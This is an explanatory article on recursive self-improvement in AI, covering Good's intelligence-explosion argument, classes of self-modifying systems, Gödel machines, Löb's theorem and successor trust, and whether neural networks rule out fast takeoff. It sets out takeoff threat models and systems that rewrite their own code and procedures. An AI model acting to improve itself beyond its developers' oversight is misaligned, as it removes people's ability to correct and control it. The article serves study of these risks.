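# Which kinds of AI systems could improve themselves rapidly, and how likely it is

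## What self-improvement is and which parts of an AI system can change

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements also make it better at producing the next ones. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for half a century it was discussed mostly by philosophers and futurists. It became practical in the 2020s, when AI companies began using their own systems to write code, run experiments and prepare new systems. If each round of improvement sped up the next one enough, progress that now takes years might take months. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call this outcome an "intelligence explosion".

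Whether an AI system could improve itself rapidly depends in part on the kind of system it is. A program that edits its own code, a neural network that adjusts its own numerical weights and a system that trains a new network have different limits, and evidence about one may be of little use for judging the others.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

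This argument has two steps. The first is that a machine can design a machine better than itself. If people managed to build a machine that is cleverer than they are and a better designer, we can reasonably expect it to design something at least a little better than itself. The second step is that the gains compound, so that each machine's advantage over its designer is enough to produce another advantage of similar size. Good's definition doesn't guarantee this, because the next machine may be harder to design than the last one by more than the designer has gained in skill.

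Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructed the argument premise by premise and named its second step the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Good's first step still holds in this case, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, whereas a steady 10% gain per generation would bring an almost elevenfold increase after 25 generations.

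Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the compounding step rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers had already pointed out that a defender needs to show only that the thesis holds for some class of systems over a limited number of generations, if those generations add up to superintelligence. This is a much weaker claim to defend, and it makes the dispute one about growth rates, which definitions cannot settle.

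Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, where better programmers build still better programmers. A system could then start improving itself while remaining worse than people at most other things. However, an explosion in programming ability would extend to other abilities, such as biology or persuasion, only to the extent that they increase with programming ability.

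### What counts as recursive

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and later machines to be designed by earlier ones. His argument is about machines building successors and doesn't require a machine to edit itself. Current authors define self-improvement differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term very broadly, for an AI that improves its own files as well as one that builds an entirely new system. It includes loops that explode, loops that only speed progress up by some multiple, and loops that quickly fizzle out. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes one AI system that designs and creates a better one, which does the same in turn. It also recounts how members of a working group of AI safety specialists soon found that they had to clarify the term. Conitzer observes that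 if the process still counts when humans carry out some of the steps, it seems to be under way already.

Better performance alone does not count as self-improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes changes that disappear when a task ends, changes that persist into later tasks, and changes to the procedures that generate and judge future changes. A chatbot that corrects its own draft makes only the first kind. A coding agent that keeps a useful new tool makes the second, and one that finds a better way to search for tools makes the third. Coding agents are hard to classify, though, because any general gain in coding skill also makes them better at editing themselves.

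### Programs, networks, weights and scaffolds

A program is a list of instructions for a computer, stored as a file. Another program can change that file, and so can the program itself.

A neural network is a program whose code describes a large calculation. Numbers representing the input pass through many layers, and at each layer the computer multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. The arrangement of the layers is called the architecture. A large language model, which is a neural network that produces text, has fairly short code but billions of weights or more. Almost everything the model can do depends on these weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

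Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. A training program feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The learning rule determines how the weights shift. Language models first learn to predict text and then go through further training, or fine-tuning, much of it now on tasks that a computer can mark. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, that this process ends in a model with frozen parameters. Its weights stay the same however many conversations it has.

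The scaffold is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, tests, memory and division of tasks. The model alone only produces text, so the scaffold runs the code it writes, returns error messages, keeps notes for later and passes parts of the job to other copies of the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) writes the whole system as a pair, (W, C), where W is the frozen weights and C is the changeable code around them.

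This is why the phrase "an AI that rewrites its own code" is ambiguous. In a traditional program, the code is the whole system. In a language model, editing the code can change the scaffold or the training recipe, but only running the training can add new skills to the weights.

### Four classes of system

The four classes below differ in which part of the AI system changes. They also differ in how much each round of improvement costs and how long it takes. These differences matter as much, because a loop with slower rounds has to gain more in each round to improve as fast.

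| Class | What changes | What stays fixed | Cost of one round | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-rewriting program | Any part of its code, including the part that decides on changes | Only the computer and the world outside | Computation to find a rewrite and to establish that it is better | No general figure; the search may be short or may never end |
| 2. Frozen model that rewrites its scaffold | Prompts, tools, tests, memory, division of tasks | The weights | Running the model to write the change, then testing the new version | Mainly the time the tests take |
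| 3. Fixed-structure learner | The weights | Architecture and learning rule | Producing training material, further training, tests | From a brief update to a long training run |
| 4. System that trains a successor | Potentially everything in the new model | The old system, which carries on as it was | Experiments, then a full training run | Currently 3 months or more for some training runs, according to Chan and colleagues; far less for small models |

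The purest example of the first class is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Large language models are not in this class. They can edit program files, but they produce those edits using weights that no one can revise line by line.

Several working systems belong to the second class. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of self-modifying agents, explains how they differ. In STOP, a program that improves other programs receives itself as input. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code repository, keeps an archive of its versions and tests each new one on coding problems. Despite its name, it relies on these tests rather than on proofs. Hyperagents can also modify the procedure that makes the modifications. Their scaffold therefore resembles the first class, but the language model that proposes the edits keeps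 its original weights.

SEAL is an example of the third class. According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), the model generates the training material used to update its own parameters. The architecture and the calculation that turns this material into new weights do not change.

In the fourth class, the AI does some or all of the work of an AI company's research staff. Conitzer tried this on a small scale as an ordinary user. After a single prompt with no real detail, an AI system trained a small language model from scratch, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that made it, which Conitzer attributes largely to the small scale his circumstances allowed. The trial shows an AI carrying out the routine work of building a model, but it falls short of even Good's first step,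 in which a machine designs one better than itself.

The length of each round could limit the fourth class most. If every round needed a three-month training run, only four would fit into a year, and each would have to produce a full year's worth of progress to achieve four years of progress in that year. Chan and colleagues suggest that repeatedly improving the same model after the main run, through further training and other enhancements, might avoid this limit, but they consider it unclear how far such methods can go. This approach would give up some of the fourth class's freedom in exchange for the shorter rounds of the second and third.

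Real systems will combine these classes. A group of software agents doing AI research might rewrite its scaffold daily, fine-tune its model weekly and train a successor twice a year, and each activity could speed up the others.

### Improvement through designs, data and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues instead classify self-improvement by the source of the gain, using labels from human evolution. Genetic self-improvement comes from changes to code and designs, including architectures, training algorithms, and even chips and manufacturing processes. In memetic self-improvement, which works through data, a system uses computation to produce something useful, such as a proof, a tool or a worked solution, and later systems build on it. Cooperative self-improvement comes from division of labour among many agents, where specialisation frees resources that the group can use to grow and specialise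 further.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, is a fixed-structure learner in the terms of the table, because its design never changed. Its network guided a search for good moves, the search produced better games than the network could have played unaided, and training on those games improved the network, which then guided a better search. This loop compounds within its domain, and its gains came from data. Genewein and colleagues also cite AlphaZero as an example of self-improvement that levels off, since repeated rounds of this sort often run into diminishing returns. Board games have rules that settle who has won, and they regard the lack of an equally dependable and fast measure of general intelligence as one of the most plausible obstacles to repeated self-improvement.

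The two divisions overlap, so one kind of system can improve in more than one way. A self-rewriting program improves genetically. A frozen model improves genetically when it rewrites its tools and memetically when it adds to its notes. Training a successor can draw on both designs and data. Cooperation has no row of its own in the table because a group of agents can be part of a scaffold or do the research that leads to a successor. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether cooperation will play a major or a minor role, because today's groups of agents often gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation.

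Chips fall within the genetic category, but they matter less over a period of months. Chan and colleagues point out that a better AI system can be used for further research almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

### Speed, jumps and self-sustaining acceleration

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and a fast takeoff is one that lasts a year or less. Authors set different time limits, and Chalmers chose "within decades" for the corresponding step to be conservative, though he thought "within years" was not unreasonable. Rapid self-improvement concerns only the rate of progress. It means that AI advances at least as much in one year as it would in several years at the recent pace, mainly through its own work. This could occur without a takeoff if it began well below human level and stopped early.

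Speed differs from discontinuity, which is a jump that skips intermediate levels. A capability that doubled every month would grow about four-thousandfold in a year and still pass through every intermediate level. Conversely, a new method might raise performance overnight after a decade of stagnation and then produce no further gains. Ord describes smooth forms of growth that eventually outpace every exponential but never reach infinity at a particular date.

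Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent jumps also come from how performance is measured. Steady improvement on the individual steps of a task can look like a sudden jump on the task as a whole. If a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes about 60%, and at 99% about 90%.

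A speed-up is harder to distinguish from self-sustaining acceleration in practice. Suppose a new AI tool doubles the pace of all AI research and then improves no further. From then on, what used to be a year's progress takes six months. In self-sustaining acceleration, the extra progress produces more or better AI researchers, who make still more progress, so the time needed keeps shrinking. Chan and colleagues express the condition for this using the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

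Rapid self-improvement does not strictly require r above 1, so an argument that the loop cannot sustain itself does not rule it out. If automation suddenly made research ten times faster, it could deliver several years' worth of progress before slowing down, even with r below 1.

### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. In 2010, Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

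Probabilities of 0 and 1 are poor choices for a question like this one, because no evidence can change them. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true. Someone who begins at 1% and meets evidence twenty times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false should move to about 17%. Someone who begins at 0 stays there, since any multiple of zero is zero, and someone who begins at 1 cannot move either. Good was a Bayesian and knew this. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data. His "unquestionably" in 1965 is hard to reconcile with that practice, given how many ways the compounding step can fail.

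Saying that a probability is neither 0 nor 1 rules out very little. Genewein and colleagues write that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", and someone could agree whether they put the probability at 0.001 or 0.9. A probability also means little unless it is clear what would make the claim true. In Ord's inclusive sense, "AI will improve itself" has arguably come true already. A more specific claim is that some AI system will achieve at least three years of progress, at the recent pace, within twelve months and before 2035, mainly through its own work. That claim could turn out false, and two people who disagree about it can at least find out which premise they disagree on.

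## What has been proved about programs that rewrite all their own code

Of the four classes of system, self-rewriting programs are the least restricted, and more theorems have been proved about them than about the others. Some of these theorems guarantee that a program will make only changes that benefit it, and others establish limits on what any program can do. People cite both kinds in arguments about rapid self-improvement, but neither contains an estimate of how fast a real system would improve.

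### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The initial program has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements.

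The program also contains axioms, which are statements that its proofs may assume. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, the resources each action uses, what the programmer knows about the environment, and the program's own starting code. Describing its own code does not lead to an infinite regress, because a program can contain everything it needs to print its own text. Other axioms define the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Time spent searching for proofs counts against this total.

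The proof searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each of them tries to build a proof. A technique can add a line only through a few fixed instructions, such as copying an axiom or applying a rule of logic to two earlier lines, so its proof can never contain an invalid step. A technique can also write a candidate for the new code, called the switchprog.

The search succeeds when a technique proves that running a particular switchprog at a certain time leads to higher utility than carrying on with the present code. The machine then runs the switchprog, which may overwrite all of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the old one.

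Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, even though a search that accepts the first improvement it finds can normally miss a better one. The proof compares switching with continuing to search, and the value of continuing already includes every better rewrite that the old code might find later. Proving that switching is better therefore proves that no other rewrite is worth waiting for. The same proof covers later rounds, because a switch that led to harmful rewrites would have lower utility. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. The switch is also optimal only relative to the given utility function, axioms and initial proof searcher, so the new code may be far from the best possible program.

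### One rewrite with its costs and gains

Some proofs of this kind are short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns reward by pressing a lever, but its initial problem solver would first spend a very long time preparing. It is easy to prove that skipping the preparation is better. In another, a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine, and the change requires so few resources that the machine does not need to calculate the exact utility of either choice.

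Other cases are harder because switching must be compared with continued search. Suppose a machine earns one point for each task it finishes, takes 1,000 steps per task and has a trillion steps left. It finds a routine that takes 500 steps per task, but installing it takes a million steps, during which all other work stops. If the search never finds anything else, switching earns more points as long as more than two million steps remain.

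Now suppose further search would lead to a third routine that takes only 100 steps per task and also needs a million steps to install. The first rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, so the machine can adopt the 100-step routine whether or not it makes that rewrite, but making both changes takes an extra million steps.

| What further search finds | Tasks finished if the machine waits | Tasks finished if it switches now |
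|---|---|---|
| Nothing better | 1,000,000,000 | 1,999,998,000 |
| The 100-step routine after 1 million steps of work | 9,999,981,000 | 9,999,972,000 |
| The 100-step routine after 100 million steps of work | 9,999,090,000 | 9,999,180,000 |

The break-even point is 10 million steps. Before the machine can install the 500-step routine, it has to prove that its search will not find the 100-step routine before that point, or that this is improbable enough. A human programmer would install the 500-step routine and accept the risk of losing a few thousand tasks out of billions.

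### Why the guarantee does not include speed

The optimality theorem applies only once the machine has found a proof. It does not limit how long that takes or guarantee a minimum gain. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a machine with limited resources cannot benefit from an improvement that it cannot prove useful within its time and memory, and that in some environments it will never prove any rewrite useful. The theorem allows for a machine that never changes its initial code.

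The proof searcher has its own speed guarantee, but it is very weak. The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their probability, which falls with every additional instruction. If a technique could find the proof in n steps, the searcher needs at most roughly n divided by the technique's probability steps. With 10 possible instructions, a technique that is 50 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the guarantee allows the search to take 10⁵⁰ times as long as the technique alone. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years for 10⁵⁰ steps, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

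Computer scientists often leave out such constants because they do not affect how running time grows with problem size. Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine can in principle remove them by rewriting its own proof searcher, while earlier designs with a fixed searcher keep slowdowns that he puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. However, the original searcher still has to find the first such rewrite. He suggests adding useful theorems as axioms to shorten the search, but leaves open which ones.

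### Hutter's fastest algorithm

One of these earlier designs shows how little an optimal bound can mean in practice. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, constructed an algorithm that, apart from a factor of 5 and some additional terms, is as fast as any program that provably solves the same problem. It needs a precise description of the problem, for example a slow program that solves it, and then runs three processes at once:

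1. With 10% of the computing time, it goes through all possible proofs and collects programs that provably give the same answers as the original within a stated time limit.
2. With another 10%, it calculates what these time limits are for the current input.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest time limit found so far, starting again with twice as many steps whenever the program does not finish.

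If some program p has a provable time limit t(x) on input x, Hutter's algorithm finishes within

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

steps. The constants c and d depend on p but not on the input, so for large enough inputs they hardly matter. But c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of L bits, it is about 40 × 2^(L+1) multiplied by the time needed to check a proof of that length. A proof of 1,000 bits, which is as much information as 125 typed characters, already makes c larger than 10³⁰⁰.

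Hutter illustrates the bound with matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps. If there is a method that provably takes only about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as many for very large n, even if nobody has found that method. For tables of any size that people use, the constant would outweigh this advantage. Hutter admits that the constants "seem to spoil a direct implementation", though he hopes that better theorem provers could make them smaller.

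### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs zero. If some programs have the property and others do not, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. A self-rewriting program therefore cannot have a perfect test for which of all possible rewrites are good.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. Textbooks prove that merge sort, a fast sorting method, puts every list in the correct order, and a machine could rely on that proof to replace a slower method. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves both that improvement is undecidable in general and that a class of self-improving programs is equivalent to the Gödel machine. These results are compatible because a Gödel machine ignores any rewrite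 whose benefit it cannot prove, so it does not need to decide every case. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem covers infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

Because of undecidability, the machine will miss some good rewrites. It could find more of them by accepting a risk of error. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use statistical tests instead of proofs.

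### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Another problem arises when the new code will base its decisions on its own proofs. The old code cannot check all these proofs in advance, so it must prove in general that whatever its successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* why it cannot do this if both use the same proof system.

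They consider an agent that has a default action and chooses a different one only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. The agent is considering whether to create a successor that follows the same rule. An outside observer would conclude that the successor cannot do worse than its own default action, because it takes another action only when it has a proof that the other action is at least as good. To reach this conclusion itself, the agent must be able to prove, for any statement φ, that if its proof system T proves φ, then φ is true. When φ is "0 = 1", this means that T can prove that it never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

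Löb's theorem is the stronger result that T proves φ whenever it proves "if T proves φ, then φ". The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent in T to "if T proves S, then φ". Suppose T proves S. Then T can also prove that it proves S, and combining the two gives φ. The same argument works inside T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ". Combined with "if T proves φ, then φ", this gives "if T proves S, then φ", which is equivalent to S. T therefore proves S, and so it proves φ.

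For the agent, φ could be the statement that some action is at least as good as the successor's default. If the agent completely trusted the successor's proofs, it could prove this for every action, good or bad, and would conclude that the default is the worst option.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe a more intuitive version, the procrastination paradox. An agent wants to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so it waits. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button. An agent that uses standard set theory presses the button now because it can't prove that its future self is trustworthy.

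Löb's theorem therefore prevents a consistent agent from approving a successor on the grounds that everything the successor proves in the same system is true. The successor may still be excellent, and an agent that relies on tests could adopt it.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines too. A Gödel machine cannot prove its own axioms consistent, so it cannot rule out that its old code would derive a contradiction and use it to justify some even better action. It then could not prove that any switch is strictly better than continuing to run the old code. The lever example seems to be an exception, since no later discovery could make up for the reward lost by waiting.

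Researchers have found several partial ways round the obstacle:

- The agent can use a weaker proof system after each rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares start with standard set theory as T₀ and let each later system in the series add the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can justify seven rewrites. They find this unsatisfactory, but an agent could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and justify a million.
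- The agent can trust its successor only on certain statements. For claims such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", which a computer can check for each t, there is an infinite sequence of true systems in which each proves the next one reliable. This allows an unlimited number of rewrites.
- The agent can use a different logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces provability with a weaker notion of what an agent may assert, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the usual rules for knowledge and belief.
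- The agent can rely on probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch first results for agents that maximise expected utility. This does not remove every difficulty, because Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier system based on probabilities was still subject to the procrastination paradox.

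*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which a system must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself and still trustworthy. Leaving this problem unsolved would make self-improvement less safe but not necessarily slower, because a developer or AI system willing to do without proof could go ahead.

### Lower bounds from complexity theory

A lower bound is the minimum number of steps that any program needs to solve a given problem. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. A simple method that compares every item with every other one makes about 500 billion. Replacing it with the best possible method would reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about 27,000, and no program, however intelligent, could reduce it further while still sorting by comparison.

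Other bounds concern how the running time grows with the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, and NP is the class whose solutions a program can check that quickly. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no program can solve every case of the hardest problems in NP exactly in such a time. A program that rewrites itself could still find better approximations, solve typical cases faster, or even enormously reduce the time for exact solutions. For a problem of size n, a reduction from 2ⁿ steps to 1.1ⁿ would leave the growth exponential, but for n = 100 the number of steps would fall from about 10³⁰ to about 14,000.

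Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some specially constructed problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on all large enough inputs. Self-improvement therefore cannot always end at an optimal program. A machine also could not simply follow the sequence of ever faster programs, because no procedure can generate all of it. Hutter's algorithm avoids the difficulty of having no fastest program by considering only programs with a proof of correctness.

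### Yampolskiy's survey of limits

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected most of these limits and many others as arguments against recursive self-improvement. He counts a system as truly recursive only if it does not have diminishing returns and its improvements keep getting larger. Limits that rule out such an open-ended process are much weaker evidence against AI making several years of progress in one year.

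Several of Yampolskiy's arguments rest on theorems that are true but too weak to support his conclusions. He cites the "no free lunch" theorems to show that a search through all possible mind designs is hopeless. As Schmidhuber notes, these theorems assume that every possible problem is equally likely, which is a very special case. Yampolskiy also says that the procrastination paradox will prevent a system from changing itself, since a later change is as good as an immediate one. But a later change is as good only if nothing is lost by waiting, and in the worked example above, every delay means fewer tasks get done.

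Yampolskiy gives more weight to a result by Matt Mahoney on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. After n rounds of self-improvement, a program's complexity can have grown only by an amount proportional to the logarithm of n, because the original program and n are enough to reconstruct the latest version. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. But algorithmic complexity ignores computing time. The rules of chess, a short training program and the random numbers used determine what a system like AlphaZero will learn. By this measure training adds almost nothing, yet it turns a system that plays at random into one that beats every human. The result also does not apply to a system that takes in new information, for instance by running experiments.

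Yampolskiy's attempted proof of impossibility fails. He imagines a program that cannot solve a problem, modifies itself, and then solves it. He considers this a contradiction, because the modification could count as part of the solution, in which case the program could solve the problem all along. The argument uses "cannot solve" in two senses. If it means that the program cannot solve the problem without changing itself, there is no contradiction. A program that cannot answer a question within a second today may be able to tomorrow, after spending the night building a table of answers. If "cannot solve" also covers everything the program might do after changing itself, the argument assumes its conclusion. His comparison with perpetual motion is no stronger, since no known law conserves intelligence the way energy is conserved.

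Yampolskiy's practical objections deserve more attention. A system may have trouble testing abilities above its own level, a change that makes it better at chess may make it worse at poker, and undetected errors may build up over many generations. These problems could slow or stop real systems, but experiments are needed to show how serious they are. Even so, he writes that we are probably very far from the upper limits and "still have plenty of room for improvement at the top".

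He also proposes a convergence theory, in which all self-improving systems that aim for superintelligence end up with the same architecture. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes, then shorten their code to gain speed until each arrives at the smallest program with that level of ability. He expects this program to resemble a practical version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

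Yampolskiy presents this as an intuition and lists exceptions himself. Systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if they specialise in different environments. The argument also has a more basic weakness, because it assumes that shorter code is faster. Hutter proved that for any program, there is another that gives the same answers and is nearly as short as the shortest provably equivalent program and nearly as fast as the fastest. However, that program is his own search algorithm applied to the shortest version, with the same enormous constants. At practical sizes, longer code is often much faster. No algorithm can reliably find the shortest program for a task. Even if all systems did converge, that would not show how long they would take or how far above the present level they would end up.

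### Large finite gains

Rapid self-improvement would not have to violate any of these theorems. For example, suppose a program makes ten rewrites, each of which doubles the speed of its search for the next. The first takes 100 days to find, the second 50 days, the third 25 days, and so on. All ten take just under 200 days, and the search ends up 1,024 times as fast.

Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the program needs to recognise only ten good rewrites. Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out either, because a series of eleven proof systems would be enough, as would ordinary testing. Lower bounds would stop the program only if its initial code were already within a factor of 1,024 of the minimum. The same theorems apply to human programmers, who have still found many faster algorithms.

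The example makes the strong assumption that each rewrite takes no more work to find than the last. If every rewrite took twice as much work as the one before, the gains in speed would only offset the extra work, and the ten rewrites would take 1,000 days. If the work quadrupled each time, they would take 280 years. The compounding step of Good's argument also depends on how fast the work grows, which the theorems do not settle. The theorems hold whether the work stays constant or quadruples, so they should barely change how likely anyone thinks rapid self-improvement is. They do suggest that, if it happens, the systems involved will probably rely more on tests than on proofs.

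## Whether a fixed neural network rules out rapid self-improvement

The programs in these theorems can replace any line of their own code. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose weights nobody can edit in this way. Some sceptics conclude that self-rewriting AI is an idea from an older kind of software, and they are largely right. They also conclude that rapid self-improvement has become much less likely, but an AI may not need to understand its own weights to improve. Researchers have built better networks for years without being able to read the weights of any of them.

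### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term "seed AI". *Seed AI*, a reference page on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code (the version of a program that people write and read) without human help. An older version of the page names the Gödel machine as a rigorous specification of such a system.

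Yudkowsky had in mind a program made of separate, readable parts, which its programmers would design from the start so that the program could improve them itself. Suppose a programmer asks such an AI to invent a better algorithm for storing and retrieving its memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but the AI can install the solution in itself and then work on the next problem with a better memory.

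Yudkowsky called the growth of human knowledge weak self-improvement. People have learned faster and faster for thousands of years because existing knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, but their brains have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve whatever produces them.

Some programs can improve themselves only once. An optimising compiler, for example, translates source code into processor instructions and makes those instructions run faster. It can compile its own source code to make itself faster. If it does this again, it produces exactly the same program, because it is faster but has no new ways to optimise.

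According to the LessWrong page, a seed AI would probably start with minimal intelligence. Yudkowsky, however, expected self-improvement to contribute little until the system already had considerable general intelligence, and he expected the programmers to do most of the work until then. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, that he had revised many of the opinions he held in 2002.

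Neural networks do not fit this plan well. The older LessWrong page warned that they might have a much harder time improving themselves.

### The argument from neural networks

The sceptics' argument has four premises:

1. Training finds a network by searching through possible weights. Nobody designs its parts, so it has no tidy modules that an AI could inspect and replace.
2. A network's knowledge and its methods of reasoning are mixed together in the same weights. A change to one can damage the other, and checking that a change is harmless may be as complicated as the network itself.
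3. Each new generation needs another training run, which can take months and cost anything from tens of millions to billions of dollars.
4. The main reason to expect a sudden takeoff was that an AI would rewrite itself.

Anyone who expects the first human-level AI to be a neural network should therefore consider a sudden takeoff less likely than before. Sceptics who argue this way usually accept that AI will help develop better AI, but expect this to be slower and more expensive. They also find it suspicious when people lose their main reason for expecting a sudden takeoff but remain just as confident that it will happen.

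That suspicion is fair, but how far the probability should fall depends on what else could cause a takeoff. Suppose someone gives self-rewriting a 30% chance of leading to a sudden takeoff, and all other routes together an independent 20% chance. The overall chance of a sudden takeoff is then 44%, and ruling out self-rewriting lowers it to 20%. If the other routes had a 40% chance, ruling out self-rewriting would lower the total only from 58% to 40%. Most replies to the sceptics are in effect arguments that these other routes should be given a high probability.

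### Weights as compiled code

Programmers have long had a similar problem with ordinary software. A compiler's output, called a binary, is a long list of processor instructions that people find very hard to read, so programmers hardly ever edit it. Instead, they change the source code and compile it again.

In *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applies this comparison to neural networks. The source code is then mostly the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and the architecture, which gives a rough skeleton of the program. Training compiles the dataset into the finished network.

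If this is right, an AI that cannot read its weights is like a programmer who cannot read a binary. It can still improve the code that defines the architecture, gathers the data, runs the training and uses the finished network. This code is readable and divided into parts, much as Yudkowsky wanted. The first two premises are true of the weights, but they do not apply to the training recipe, which keeps the data and the learning rule in separate files.

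The comparison is less helpful for predicting results. A compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, so a programmer can often work out what a change will do before compiling it. Nobody can work out from a training recipe everything the finished network will be able to do. Compiling also usually takes seconds or minutes, while training can take months.

Most of the source code in Karpathy's sense is data. He observes that architectures and training systems have become more standardised, so most development work now consists of collecting and cleaning datasets. An AI that rewrites a few thousand lines of training code changes only part of what determines the result, and would also need to find or produce better data.

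Some critics of the sceptics go further and expect AI systems to learn to edit weights directly. AI has learned to predict how proteins fold without simulating all the physics, and these critics suggest it could predict the effects of changing weights in the same way. But protein-folding systems learned from many structures that scientists had measured. An AI that edits weights would need similar feedback about which changes help, and ordinary training already provides this for every weight at once by running the network on examples. Direct editing would have to need less computation than training, or be more precise, to be worth using.

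### Better tools and better successors

An AI can also improve without changing its weights, by building better tools. People are very bad at working out by hand whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. This is one of the hardest problems in NP, but people have written programs called constraint solvers that can handle many very long lists. With these programs, they do far better than they could unaided. A language model that writes itself a solver gains ability in the same way.

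It can also make itself faster. Pruning removes weights that hardly affect the output, distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. If such changes made a model four times as fast, the same computers could do four times as much research with it. Some of these gains have a clear limit. For example, once quantisation has reduced each weight from 16 bits to 4, it can halve the number of bits only twice more, to a single bit.

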